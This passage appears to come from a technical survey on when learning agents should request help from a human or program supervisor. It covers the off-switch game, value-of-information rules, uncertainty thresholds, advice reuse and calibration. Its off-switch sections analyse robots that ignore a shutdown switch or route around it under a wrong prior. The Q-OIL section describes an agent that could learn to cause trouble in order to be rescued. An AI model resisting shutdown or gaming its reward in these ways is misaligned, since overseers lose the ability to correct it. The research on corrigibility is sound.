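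For each possible answer, the agent works out the policy it would then follow and compares it with its present policy, evaluating both with the beliefs it would have after the answer. An answer can lower the reward the agent expects even when it helps the agent make a better decision. For example, a robot may learn that its goal is worth half as much as it thought. Evaluating both policies under the same beliefs keeps this drop out of the comparison, so the gain from an answer is never negative.

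The agent then averages the gain over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracts the cost of the question. It asks the question with the highest result, provided that result is positive. Cohn and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal if the agent can ask only one question and never changes its policy after the answer. The method is "myopic" because it ignores anything the agent may learn later.

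They tested it on a decision tree with two moves and on a grid of nine squares. No people took part. The program drew thousands of possible worlds and took each answer from the world it had drawn. For questions about transitions in the tree, the chosen question improved the agent's results by 0.0202 on average, compared with 0.0137 for a random question and 0.0203 for the best fixed question, picked with hindsight. The agent's forecast of the gain averaged 0.0212, close to the actual 0.0202, so it showed in advance that a question costing 0.03 was not worth asking.

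The forecast was too high when the agent also received information it had not asked for. It stayed at 0.0212, but the question added only 0.0164 when the agent received one random extra fact and 0.0121 when it received two. At a cost of 0.015, an agent about to receive two such facts would over-ask.

Timing also mattered for questions about transitions. In the grid, the agent gained 0.715 when it asked before its first move and 0.869 when it waited until an answer could change its next move, because by then it knew which dangerous square it was near. Waiting made no difference for questions about rewards.

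Cohn and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by Chernova and Veloso, in which the agent requests a demonstration whenever it cannot confidently choose an action. If every action in a state leads to the same next state, that agent may ask even though the expected gain from asking is zero. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) compared the two principles directly in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* and found that questions chosen for their expected gain tended to be more valuable than questions chosen to reduce the agent's uncertainty about its policy. A hybrid could do better than either when computing time was short.

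Computing time is the main obstacle to using expected gain more widely. The agent must replan for every possible answer to every question it considers, and Cohn and colleagues needed 200 to 500 samples to estimate the averages even in these tiny worlds.

### When the agent is unsure what the person wants

An agent may know exactly what its actions will do and still not know whether the person would like the result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this case with one robot and one person. The robot can carry out an action that is worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

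If the person approves the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the formula from the five-head example, with "act" and "switch off" as the two actions. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

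Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user and believes that the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user approves with probability 0.6, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. Both ranges have the same variance, 833, but asking adds 8 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second.

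#### Human error

When asking gains only 0.5, a small chance of a misleading reply can cancel the gain. Neth supposes that the user's reply is misleading with probability ε, because the user misjudges, lies or is misheard. In the −10 to 90 case, asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is worth 40, so it is the better choice if ε is above about 1.2%. By the same calculation, asking remains worthwhile in the −40 to 60 case until ε reaches about 31%.

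Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give expected values that hold for any belief about U and allow the person to make different kinds of mistake at different rates. It follows from them that asking is better than acting when

P(U < 0) × P(person blocks a bad action) × average harm > P(U ≥ 0) × P(person blocks a good action) × average benefit

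The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit the person throws away.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × (average sensitivity of approval to U) − |μ| × P(person overrules the robot)

Here the value of asking does depend on variance, but the variance is multiplied by how much the person's approval depends on whether the action is good. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool is nearly certain what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would give it almost no information about the quality of its driving, so the car should not offer the choice.

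These models also assume that asking costs nothing. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, drop that assumption and find that the best policy will sometimes take an action it is uncertain about without asking. They regard this as reasonable, since a household robot that requested approval before touching each mug and cushion would be nearly useless. In the −10 to 90 case, any cost above 0.5 would stop the assistant from asking.

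A supervisor may also lack information that the agent has. In an example by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which system is running. The payoffs are:

| | Old code | New code |
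|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell the two kinds of code apart and does best to approve only on the new system, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so always asking is a mistake even though both parties are fully rational.

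#### The objection from a wrong prior

All these calculations use the agent's own beliefs, which its designers may have got wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot values the risky option at 2 or 54 instead. A faulty robot takes that option whatever the person recommends, because it expects at least 2. As a result, one game in twenty ends in a loss of 50. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 per game, which is more than the highest possible payoff of 2.

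An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the robot values switching off at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. When Carey instead requires the robot to obey the switch, the person can earn 0.9 on average by recommending the safe option and switching off any robot that disobeys. This fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as the wrong reward function.

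Neth points out that once people's replies can mislead, whether the robot in the off-switch game defers depends on its prior over human preferences. The game was attractive because the robot was supposed to defer even if designers specified those preferences incorrectly, but the prior is presumably just as hard to specify.

The objection applies to every rule in which the agent calculates the value of asking. If all five heads are wrong in the same way, the agent calculates that asking has zero value exactly when it most needs help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept part of this objection, warning that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A designer can reduce the risk by requiring the agent to ask about certain actions whatever value it calculates, though this causes some over-asking.

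### When randomness is a reason to ask

Da Silva and colleagues based requests on epistemic uncertainty, but a supervisor can sometimes remove aleatoric uncertainty too. After thousands of crossings, the robot beside the hole has an epistemic variance close to zero, while the variance of its return is still 0.75. At that variance, the value of a request depends on what the supervisor can do. If the supervisor can only name a direction, the robot is just as likely to fall after asking, and the request is wasted. If the supervisor can take over the controls and steer without slipping, crossing is worth 1 instead of 0.5, so the request is worth 0.5.

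*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) similarly argues that a classifier should defer when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, not whenever it is ambiguous.

*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) describes HULA, an agent that uses the variance of the return to decide when to ask for help. HULA learns M, the average of the squared return, as well as the usual action value Q, and computes the variance as M − Q².

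The rule for learning M comes from squaring the return. If the agent receives a reward r and then a further return R′, the total is r + γR′, and its square is r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′². Averaging gives

M(s, a) = E[r² + 2γ r Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in the next state s′. The published equation omits the r in the middle term, and anyone who copies it will get large errors. Suppose a move earns nothing and leads to a certain reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. The return is always 0.9, so its variance is 0. The correct rule gives M = 0.81 and a variance of 0, but the printed one gives M = 2.61 and a variance of 1.8. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) describes a way to avoid the second moment altogether, by learning the variance from a Bellman equation of its own.

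HULA trains without any supervisor. In use, it asks whenever the variance is at or above the threshold. (The paper's introduction has it asking when the variance falls below the threshold, but its algorithm has the comparison the right way round.)

Singi and colleagues tested HULA on small grids, with a program as the supervisor. On two "slippery" grids, the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. One grid contained traps that ended the episode, and the other had a shortcut through a dangerous alley. The supervisor's moves never slipped, so a request removed the randomness. This is the most favourable case for an aleatoric trigger. A supervisor whose moves also slipped would have helped much less, because the agent could learn the best moves by itself.

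In a third grid the agent never slipped, but it saw only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it, and several places looked identical. The same action could lead to the goal from one of these places and into a wall from another. The outcomes looked random to the agent, and training couldn't change that because the view didn't contain the information needed to tell the places apart. The supervisor saw the whole map and could supply that information.

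### A price on requests

Singi and colleagues compared HULA with an agent that learned when to ask by trial and error. This agent has "ask the supervisor" as an extra action and learns its value like that of any other action. If the supervisor always chooses the best action and asking carries no penalty, no other action can be worth more than asking, so the agent learns to ask all the time.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty c from the reward at every request. The agent then asks only if

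(value of letting the supervisor act) − (value of the agent's own best action) > c

The penalty c therefore works as a threshold. Unlike a variance threshold, it applies directly to the benefit of asking and has the same units as the reward. On open floor, where the supervisor would only confirm the robot's move, any positive penalty exceeds the benefit of asking. Beside the hole, with a supervisor who can steer, the robot asks if c is below 0.5.

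An agent that is penalised for asking can also plan ahead to ask. In the earlier example, the robot could take a short route past the hole, worth 0.45 without help, or a detour worth 0.73. If it can ask beside the hole, the short route is worth 0.9 × (1 − c), which beats the detour when c is below 0.19. HULA learns its action values as if no supervisor existed, so it takes the detour and never reaches the square where asking would have been worthwhile.

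The same thing happened in the shortcut world, where the penalised agent headed for the alley and asked for help there, while HULA mostly went around it. Singi and colleagues varied the threshold and the penalty, and compared the returns each agent earned for a given number of requests. They also measured the true variance of states by repeated simulation, and checked how many of the states with the highest variance were among those HULA ranked highest.

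| Setting | Top five found | Top ten found | HULA's returns compared with the penalised agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap world | 80% | 80% | Similar |
| Shortcut world | 20% | 60% | Lower |
| Limited view | 80% | 70% | Higher with three to eight requests, similar with more |

HULA found only one of the five most uncertain states in the shortcut world (20%). This miss matters most when the supervisor can answer only a few requests. The results come from three small grids with a supervisor that never errs, so they don't show how return variance would perform with a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

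The penalty has practical drawbacks too. A designer who wants fewer requests has to train a new agent with a higher penalty, whereas HULA's threshold can be changed at any time after training. A high penalty can also distort the task. In the shortcut world, Singi and colleagues found no penalty that produced an agent able to finish with two requests. The most serious drawback is that an agent can learn the value of asking only by asking. Each penalised agent on the slippery grids made about 70,000 requests during training. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 194 hours to answer them.

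## How asking changes exploration and learning

When an agent hands over a decision, it gives up the experience it would have gained by deciding itself. Many exploration methods steer the agent toward that experience, so a rule for when to ask for help can work against them.

### The conflict with optimistic exploration

In optimistic exploration, the agent gives each action a bonus that grows with its uncertainty about that action's value, and takes the action with the highest sum of mean value and bonus. In the five-head example, action A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and action B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45. With a bonus of one standard deviation, B scores 1.25 and A scores 1.1, so the agent tries B. With a request threshold of 0.1, the same agent asks for help, because the average variance across the two actions is 0.105. If the supervisor names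 A, the agent gets one more observation of an action it already knows well, and the heads disagree about B as much as before.

An agent can use the same heads both to explore and to decide when to ask. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) builds on bootstrapped DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning with several heads. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows its preferences to the end. Heads 3 and 5 prefer B, so the agent would try B in about two episodes out of five. In Chen and colleagues' method, the agent also asks the supervisor for help when its heads disagree. The supervisor's answer then replaces exploration, so the agent explores mainly where its heads already agree and it has least to learn.

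This does no harm if B leads into a hole and the supervisor is always available. It matters if B is better than the supervisor thinks, or if the agent must later act alone. To choose well by itself, the agent has to know that A is good and that B is no better.

### How the threshold shapes the data

With a low threshold, the agent asks almost everywhere, so its data come mostly from the supervisor's route. It learns what the recommended actions are worth but seldom tries the others, so inflated estimates of bad actions can survive. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* reports a severe case, in which agents trained for 100,000 steps on a small grid and the supervisor was a program that knew the shortest path. A budget of 5,000 answers helped every agent except one that asked at random moments. With a budget of 50,000, learning collapsed for the agent that asked at every step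 until the budget ran out. Agents that timed their requests by uncertainty or novelty left much of the larger budget unused, and their learning suffered less.

With a high threshold, the agent collects nearly all its own data, including every fall, and may stop asking for help before it has learned the task. In a second experiment on the same grid, the supervisor became available only at step 25,000. By then, the agents that relied on uncertainty or state novelty had settled on poor policies, and they failed to learn from the supervisor. Every failed attempt on this grid earned 0, so an agent that had never reached the goal could become quite certain that all its actions were worth 0.

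*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* addresses this problem by measuring how unfamiliar the *advice* is. The agent trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, and treats the remaining error as novelty. It trains the first network only on states where it has received advice, so its own experience cannot make a state look familiar. This agent did learn from the late supervisor, with either budget.

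Chen and colleagues argue that a fixed uncertainty threshold is hard to choose because uncertainty changes during training and its scale differs between tasks. Their agent therefore compares its uncertainty in the current state with its uncertainty at recent steps, and asks for help if the current value is higher than a set proportion of the recent ones. The threshold falls as the agent learns, which spreads requests over more of the training and moves them to states where the agent is less uncertain.

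However, such a threshold is purely relative. An agent that asks whenever its uncertainty is higher than on 70% of recent steps will ask on about 30% of steps while its uncertainty holds steady, even if it has mastered the task. It asks less often only while its uncertainty is dropping, and it stops only when its budget for asking runs out.

### RCMP step by step

RCMP, short for Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice, uses a fixed threshold. The agent starts with untrained value estimates and an initial policy, and then repeats these steps:

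1. Observe the current state s.
2. Compute the uncertainty u(s) from the variance among the heads.
3. Check whether u(s) is above the threshold and whether the supervisor is available.
4. If both are true, ask the supervisor for an action.
5. Otherwise, choose an action with the agent's own policy and its usual exploration.
6. Carry out the action and observe the reward and the next state.
7. Update the value estimates and the policy.

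The availability check can represent a person who is present for only part of training. Da Silva and colleagues used it in their experiments to enforce a budget.

In the last step, the agent updates on a recommended action as it would on any other. It learns what reward followed, but not that the supervisor preferred this action to the alternatives. As a result, it learns less from each answer, but it can also discard bad advice and eventually outperform its supervisor.

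Da Silva and colleagues tested RCMP on Gridworld, the grid with holes, and on Pong, where the agent has to hit a ball past an opponent. For Pong they used A3C, which learns both a policy and an estimate of each state's value.

| | Gridworld | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | DQN | A3C |
| What the five heads estimate | Action values | State values |
| Threshold | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Supervisor | Program with the optimal policy | Trained agent that had won a game 21–0 |
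| Length of training | 1,000 episodes | 3 million steps |
| Repetitions | 200 | 20 |
| Shaded band in the graphs | 90% interval | 60% interval |
| RCMP compared with importance advising | Tied, with less advice | Scored higher, with less advice |

In Gridworld, the agents could receive at most 700 steps of advice. Once RCMP's uncertainty passed the threshold, the supervisor advised it until the end of the episode, a rule that does not appear in the published algorithm. RCMP stopped asking early in training, without using all 700 steps. It did better than an agent that received advice at random and one that received none, but only tied with importance advising, the method based on the supervisor's value gap. According to the paper's summary, however, RCMP outperformed importance advising in both tasks.

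The saving in advice is also hard to interpret. Importance advising depends on the trained supervisor's values, which don't change as the learner improves, so it keeps giving advice until the budget runs out. Its use of all 700 steps of advice therefore doesn't show that fewer would have worked less well. A fairer test would have limited it to the number of steps RCMP used.

In Pong, RCMP began to outperform learning without advice after about a million steps, long after it had stopped asking. Its lead over the other methods was clearer than in Gridworld, but the evidence is weaker because it rests on 20 runs and a 60% confidence interval. A 95% interval would be more than twice as wide. In Pong, the heads estimated one value per state, so there was no average over actions. Both experiments used the same kind of uncertainty estimate, although later tests have tried others.

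### When the same answer doesn't stop the requests

Averaging the variance over actions can keep an agent asking about a state long after the supervisor has shown it what to do. Suppose a state has four actions, each with a variance of 0.2, and the supervisor always recommends the same one. The agent takes that action until its variance is close to 0. The average is then

(0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.15

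The agent's uncertainty is still above the Gridworld threshold of 0.11, so it asks again. It gets the same answer and learns nothing directly about the other three actions. It would keep asking until the variance of each fell below about 0.147.

The problem grows with the number of actions. With two actions the average would be 0.1 and the agent would act alone, but with ten it would be 0.18.

This loop is weaker in practice because the heads share most of their network, so training on the recommended action also changes the estimates for the other three actions. The agent also explores on its own when its uncertainty is below the threshold or the supervisor is unavailable, and what it learns can carry over to similar states. RCMP did stop asking in Gridworld, so the loop was not permanent there. But shared weights can also make the heads agree about an action the agent has never tried, so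 the agent stops asking even if they are wrong.

An alternative is to use only the variance of the action with the highest estimated value, as the uncertainty-based agent in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* does. If the agent in the example prefers the action it has been shown, u(s) is close to 0 and the agent stops asking. But this rule can cause under-asking. In the five-head example, it would use only the variance of action A, which is 0.01, so the agent would never ask about B, even though two heads give B the highest value.

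Chen and colleagues instead get more from the answer by using it to train the value estimates directly. They add a penalty during training unless the recommended action's value exceeds every other action's value by a set margin. If the recommended action is at 0.7, its closest rival is at 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.1. Training then raises the recommended action's value and lowers its rival's. If every head learned this way, they would all rank the recommended action first without the agent having to try the others. The risk is that a supervisor's mistake directly distorts the value estimates, whereas in RCMP it affects them only through the rewards that follow.

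### Reusing past advice

An agent can also remember the supervisor's advice. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing methods could not detect whether the agent had already asked in a nearly identical state. A table of past answers is no use in a video game because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. They therefore trained a second network to predict the supervisor's action and used dropout to estimate that network's uncertainty.

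In this network, low uncertainty means the state resembles one the supervisor has already given advice on, so the agent can follow the predicted advice without asking. The three untried actions from the earlier example no longer matter, because the network learns what the supervisor would do rather than the value of each action.

İlhan and colleagues let the agent ask at every step until it had used 10,000 answers, in a training run of 3 million steps. The agent then reused the advice in about half the episodes, and only on steps where it would otherwise have explored. They limited reuse this way so that the agent would still gather varied experience of its own. Because the supervisors were trained agents, the researchers could check every reused action against what the supervisor would have recommended.

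| Game | Times the agent reused advice | Share that matched the supervisor | Final score: no advice | Final score: advice only | Final score: advice and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 67,198 | 54% | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 |
| Freeway | 104,770 | 85% | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| Pong | 72,581 | 68% | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 |

Each answer led to between seven and ten further advised steps. The gain in Pong was large even though almost a third of the reused actions were wrong. These figures are averages over only three runs.

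In a follow-up, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) also used the same kind of network to decide when to ask. Their agent, AIR, asks when the network's uncertainty about the supervisor's action exceeds a threshold. After each round of training, AIR sets this threshold to the 90th percentile of the network's uncertainty on the stored states for which it predicts the advice correctly. As AIR collects advice, more states become familiar and it asks less often.

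AIR had the highest or nearly the highest final score in five Atari games, but most of the improvement came from reusing advice. In Q\*bert, allowing reuse beyond the exploration steps raised the final score from 2,359 to 3,764. Also timing the requests by uncertainty raised it only to 3,814. An agent that received the same 25,000 answers but didn't reuse them had a final score of 2,278, lower than the 3,155 of an agent that received no advice.

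*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates the two effects more directly. It compares an agent that asks when its own value estimates are uncertain, with and without advice reuse, with one that asks at every step until its budget runs out. The scores below are averages over all of training and over ten runs.

| Game | No advice | Asks at every step | Asks when uncertain | Asks when uncertain, with reuse | AIR |
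|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 820 | 822 | 832 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Q\*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 874 | 1,200 | 1,163 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 3,739 | 4,047 | 4,006 |

Without reuse, asking when uncertain was no better than asking at every step. None of the differences between those two columns is as large as twice its standard error. This also weakens the case for RCMP, which Da Silva and colleagues never compared with an agent that used up its advice at the start. For an agent with reuse, it made little difference whether it timed its requests by its own uncertainty or by that of its model of the supervisor. Reusing the answers mattered more for learning in these games than timing the requests. Timing could still matter a great deal where a single mistake has serious consequences, which these games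 do not test.

### Asking for help once stuck

PAINT (proactive agent interventions) takes the opposite approach to RCMP, letting the agent explore by itself and ask for help only when it can no longer continue. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues designed it for robots that practise for long periods without anyone resetting the scene (*When to Ask for Help*, 2022). If a robot arm pushes a mug out of reach, for example, it will learn nothing more until someone puts the mug back.

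Xie and colleagues call such a state *irreversible*, a term that applies only to the agent, since the supervisor can undo it. Even a supervisor could not undo the traps in Kosoy's example, and theoretical guarantees for those traps need different assumptions.

The agent trains a classifier to estimate whether its current state is reversible, and requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. Before asking, it can take some random steps to collect more examples of stuck states. In a maze, it learned less efficiently without these steps. The supervisor then resets the scene and labels the states the agent has visited since the last reset, and the agent retrains its classifier.

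The supervisor needs to label only a few states. Once the agent is stuck it stays stuck, so each stretch of experience has at most one point where reversible states end and irreversible ones begin. To find it, the supervisor labels the middle state, discards the half that cannot contain this point, and repeats. About 15 labels are enough for 25,000 steps.

PAINT also teaches the agent to avoid getting stuck. Every step in an irreversible state earns slightly less than the worst ordinary reward, R_min, so the value of entering one is

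(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where ε is a small positive number. If the worst ordinary reward is 0, ε is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, this value is −10. Any route that keeps the agent free is worth at least 0.

Xie and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect classifier leads to a nearly optimal policy, but the guarantee is loose. With the same numbers, a highest reward of 1 and a classifier error of at most 0.01, it allows the policy to fall short of optimal by up to 220. No policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy.

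The experiments are more encouraging. In simulation, the agent needed 80 resets in a task that involved moving a mug on a table and 124 in one that involved inserting a peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many, and the agent's requests became rarer as training went on. It used 1,021 labels in the mug task and 2,083 in the peg task. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets before its performance levelled off.

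PAINT frees the supervisor from watching, but the agent still has to make each kind of mistake before it can learn to recognise it. That is acceptable when the agent is moving a mug that a person can reach, but not when a fall would break the robot. Xie and colleagues note that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may mistake them for reversible ones and considerably delay the request for help. They did not test PAINT on a physical robot.

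### Learning from people

Requests about single states are awkward for people, who need to see what led up to the state and must be ready to answer at any time. *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the agent request a demonstration of a whole episode. After each attempt, the agent computes the attempt's average *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the value it predicted at one step and the reward plus the value it predicted at the next. If this average is among the highest of its recent attempts, the agent requests a demonstration from the starting position of the most uncertain of those attempts.

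When programs gave the demonstrations, this agent converged more than 50% faster than four other methods in three simulated navigation tasks. In a pilot study with 18 people, it again learned faster and took less of their time. However, its measure of uncertainty also includes randomness in outcomes. For the robot beside the hole, an accurate prediction of 0.5 still misses the outcome by 0.75 on average, so the agent could keep requesting demonstrations it no longer needs.

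People also differ from the programs that usually stand in for them. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people who supervised simulated robot arms and could take over at any moment. They tended to step in after progress had stalled rather than after a single bad action. Their corrections were often worse than what a trained policy would have done, so an agent that simply copied them would learn from flawed examples. The robots' final policies often solved the task in a different way.

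The Q-OIL method applies optimism to the human's actions by adding a bonus to the reward whenever a person has intervened. This encourages the agent to explore around the correction without having to copy it. The bonus loses influence as interventions become rarer.

A simple bonus would teach the agent to get into trouble in order to be rescued, because ordinary Q-learning passes the discounted bonus back to the step before the intervention. With a bonus of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, that step gains 0.18 in value. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of value estimates. The set that guides the policy includes the bonus, but takes its estimates of later value from a second set learned only from the task's own rewards. An agent that asks for help would need the same separation if its designers rewarded it for following advice.

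In experiments on a physical robot arm, with one person supervising three tasks, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than the methods it was compared with and needed almost 30% less human effort. The person decided when to intervene, so the experiments don't show how well the agent would have timed its own requests.

Other recent systems reuse human corrections to reduce the need for further ones. *BEE* (2026) learns how a person would correct a proposed action. It keeps the policy close to the corrections where they are consistent, and gives it more room to improve from rewards where they vary. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses estimated action values to detect when a robot has stopped making progress, then steers it towards promising states from past interventions. It concludes that slow, unproductive exploration is a bigger problem in this kind of training than catastrophic failure. *UniIntervene++*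 (2026) trains the intervening program alongside the robot's policy. The program decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, and a person can still step in if it fails.

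## Calibration and the meaning of a threshold

A variance threshold works as intended only if the agent's variance estimates are accurate. The threshold rule does not show when they are wrong, so someone has to compare the agent's estimates with what happens.

### Testing an agent's intervals

In a simulator, a tester can place the agent in a state, make it take a chosen action and let it follow its policy until the episode ends. The discounted rewards add up to one observed return. After many rollouts from many states, the tester calculates how often the true value lies inside the agent's stated interval and compares that share with the stated confidence level.

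When errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the agent's stated standard deviation is half the true one, its 90% interval extends only 0.82 true standard deviations each way and contains the true value about 59% of the time. The stated variance is then a quarter of the true variance, so an agent with a variance threshold of 0.1 doesn't ask for help until the true variance reaches 0.4. If the stated standard deviation is twice the true one, the 90% interval contains the true value 99.9% of the time, and the agent starts asking at a true variance of 0.025.

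The tester also has to decide what counts as the true value. An action value is an average over returns, so an interval based on epistemic uncertainty should contain that average but need not contain any single return. After 400 attempts, the robot beside the hole had a posterior mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04, which gives a 90% interval from 0.43 to 0.57. Every return there is either +1 or −1, so no single return falls inside the interval, although the estimate is sound. Averaging the returns solves this but takes many rollouts. The average of 100 returns has a standard error of 0.087, which is larger than the agent's standard deviation, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 7,500 rollouts.

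High coverage can also make a poor estimator look good, because any estimator can reach full coverage by making its intervals wide enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) therefore reports the average width of its intervals alongside their coverage. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) also gives both figures for its 90% intervals on a policy's return.

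An agent can have correct coverage and intervals of reasonable width but still ask at the wrong moments. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in half of all states and 0.5 in the other half, and it reports the same interval, ±0.64, in every state. The interval covers practically every case in the easy half and 80% in the hard half, or 90% overall. The agent passes the coverage test, but because u(s) is the same in every state, any threshold makes it ask either in all states or in none.

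A threshold is therefore useful only if the uncertainty estimates rank states correctly and are at the right level. A uniform error in level is easy to correct. If the agent's estimates are a quarter of the true variance everywhere, the designer can lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0.025. But changing the threshold can't correct an estimator that ranks dangerous states as less uncertain than safe ones.

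### Three estimators on four tasks

In *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, Nuttall (2022) compared three ways of computing u(s) for RCMP: an ensemble of complete networks, Monte Carlo dropout and a variance network. The supervisor was a trained network that could answer up to 2,000 requests per run. The agents learned to balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swing up a two-link arm (Acrobot), drive an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car) and land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). All three methods used the same threshold within each task. The table gives the average number of requests over 15 runs.

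| Task | Threshold | Counted at episode | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.3 | 30 | 1 | 2,000 | 262 |
| Acrobot | 0.05 | 150 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mountain Car | 0.7 | 150 | 174 | 780 | 2,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 16 | 150 | 427 | 2,000 | 1,924 |

The same threshold produced very different behaviour on Cartpole. By episode 30, the dropout agent had used its whole budget and kept the pole up for 30 steps on average, compared with 49 for an agent that received no advice. The agent with the variance network kept it up for 165 steps after 262 requests.

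The ensemble agent had made only one request by then, so it under-asked while it was bad at the task. It over-asked once it was good, making 791 of its requests between episodes 50 and 100, when its score rose only from 188 to 199 out of a possible 200.

Dropout's uncertainty kept rising even after the agent had solved the task. Nuttall found no explanation for this, but the growing scale of the action values is a likely one. With the discount factor of 0.995 in these experiments, an agent that keeps the pole up for 20 steps earns a return of about 19, and one that lasts all 200 steps earns about 127. Dropout switches off parts of the sum that produces each value, so the spread of its estimates tends to grow in proportion to the values. A value 6.6 times as large would then have a variance about 44 times as large. Scale could also explain the ensemble's slow start, since untrained networks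 all give values near zero, and these can't differ by much even though the networks have learned nothing yet.

Over all of training, the variance network scored significantly higher than the ensemble on Cartpole and Acrobot, and about the same on the other two tasks. Dropout scored lowest on all four. But Nuttall had first tried 24 combinations of threshold and method setting for each method on each task, with 15 runs per combination. That is 360 runs and up to 720,000 requests per method on each task. A person who took ten seconds per answer would need up to 2,000 hours to respond to them, so this way of choosing a threshold is realistic only when the supervisor is a program.

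### Better calibration without better use of advice

Nuttall also tested the three methods for calibration. The test treats each method's mean and variance as a normal distribution and checks, at a series of confidence levels p, what share p̂ of the observed outcomes falls within the stated range. The calibration error is

CE = Σ (p − p̂)²

A 90% range that covers only 59% of outcomes adds 0.31², or about 0.1, to this sum. The sum grows with the number of levels, so errors are comparable only when computed at the same levels.

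On a simple curve-fitting task with 2,000 noisy examples, the variance network's error was 0.003, compared with 2.71 for dropout and 5.35 for the ensemble. This comparison favours the variance network because nearly all the uncertainty in the task was noise. Dropout and ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty, which should be small after 2,000 examples.

For action values, Nuttall ran 100 rollouts from the start state and compared their returns with the predicted distributions at the end of training. None of the methods was well calibrated, and most underestimated the uncertainty. The variance network underestimated it on every task except Cartpole, even though its average uncertainty was higher than the other two methods'.

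On Lunar Lander, the ensemble had a calibration error of 1.11 and the variance network 5.66. Yet the two agents scored about the same with a fixed threshold, and with an adaptive threshold the badly calibrated variance network scored much higher. Nuttall concludes that calibration may matter less for requesting advice than one would expect.

The result shows that this calibration error is a poor guide to how well an agent will use advice. It is weaker evidence that calibration itself is unimportant. The test covered one state and one action after training, whereas the agents made most of their requests much earlier and in many states. It also checked single returns, which penalises an accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The calibration error measures only the level of the estimates, while an agent with a tuned or relative threshold depends mainly on their ranking.

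### Agreement where there are no data

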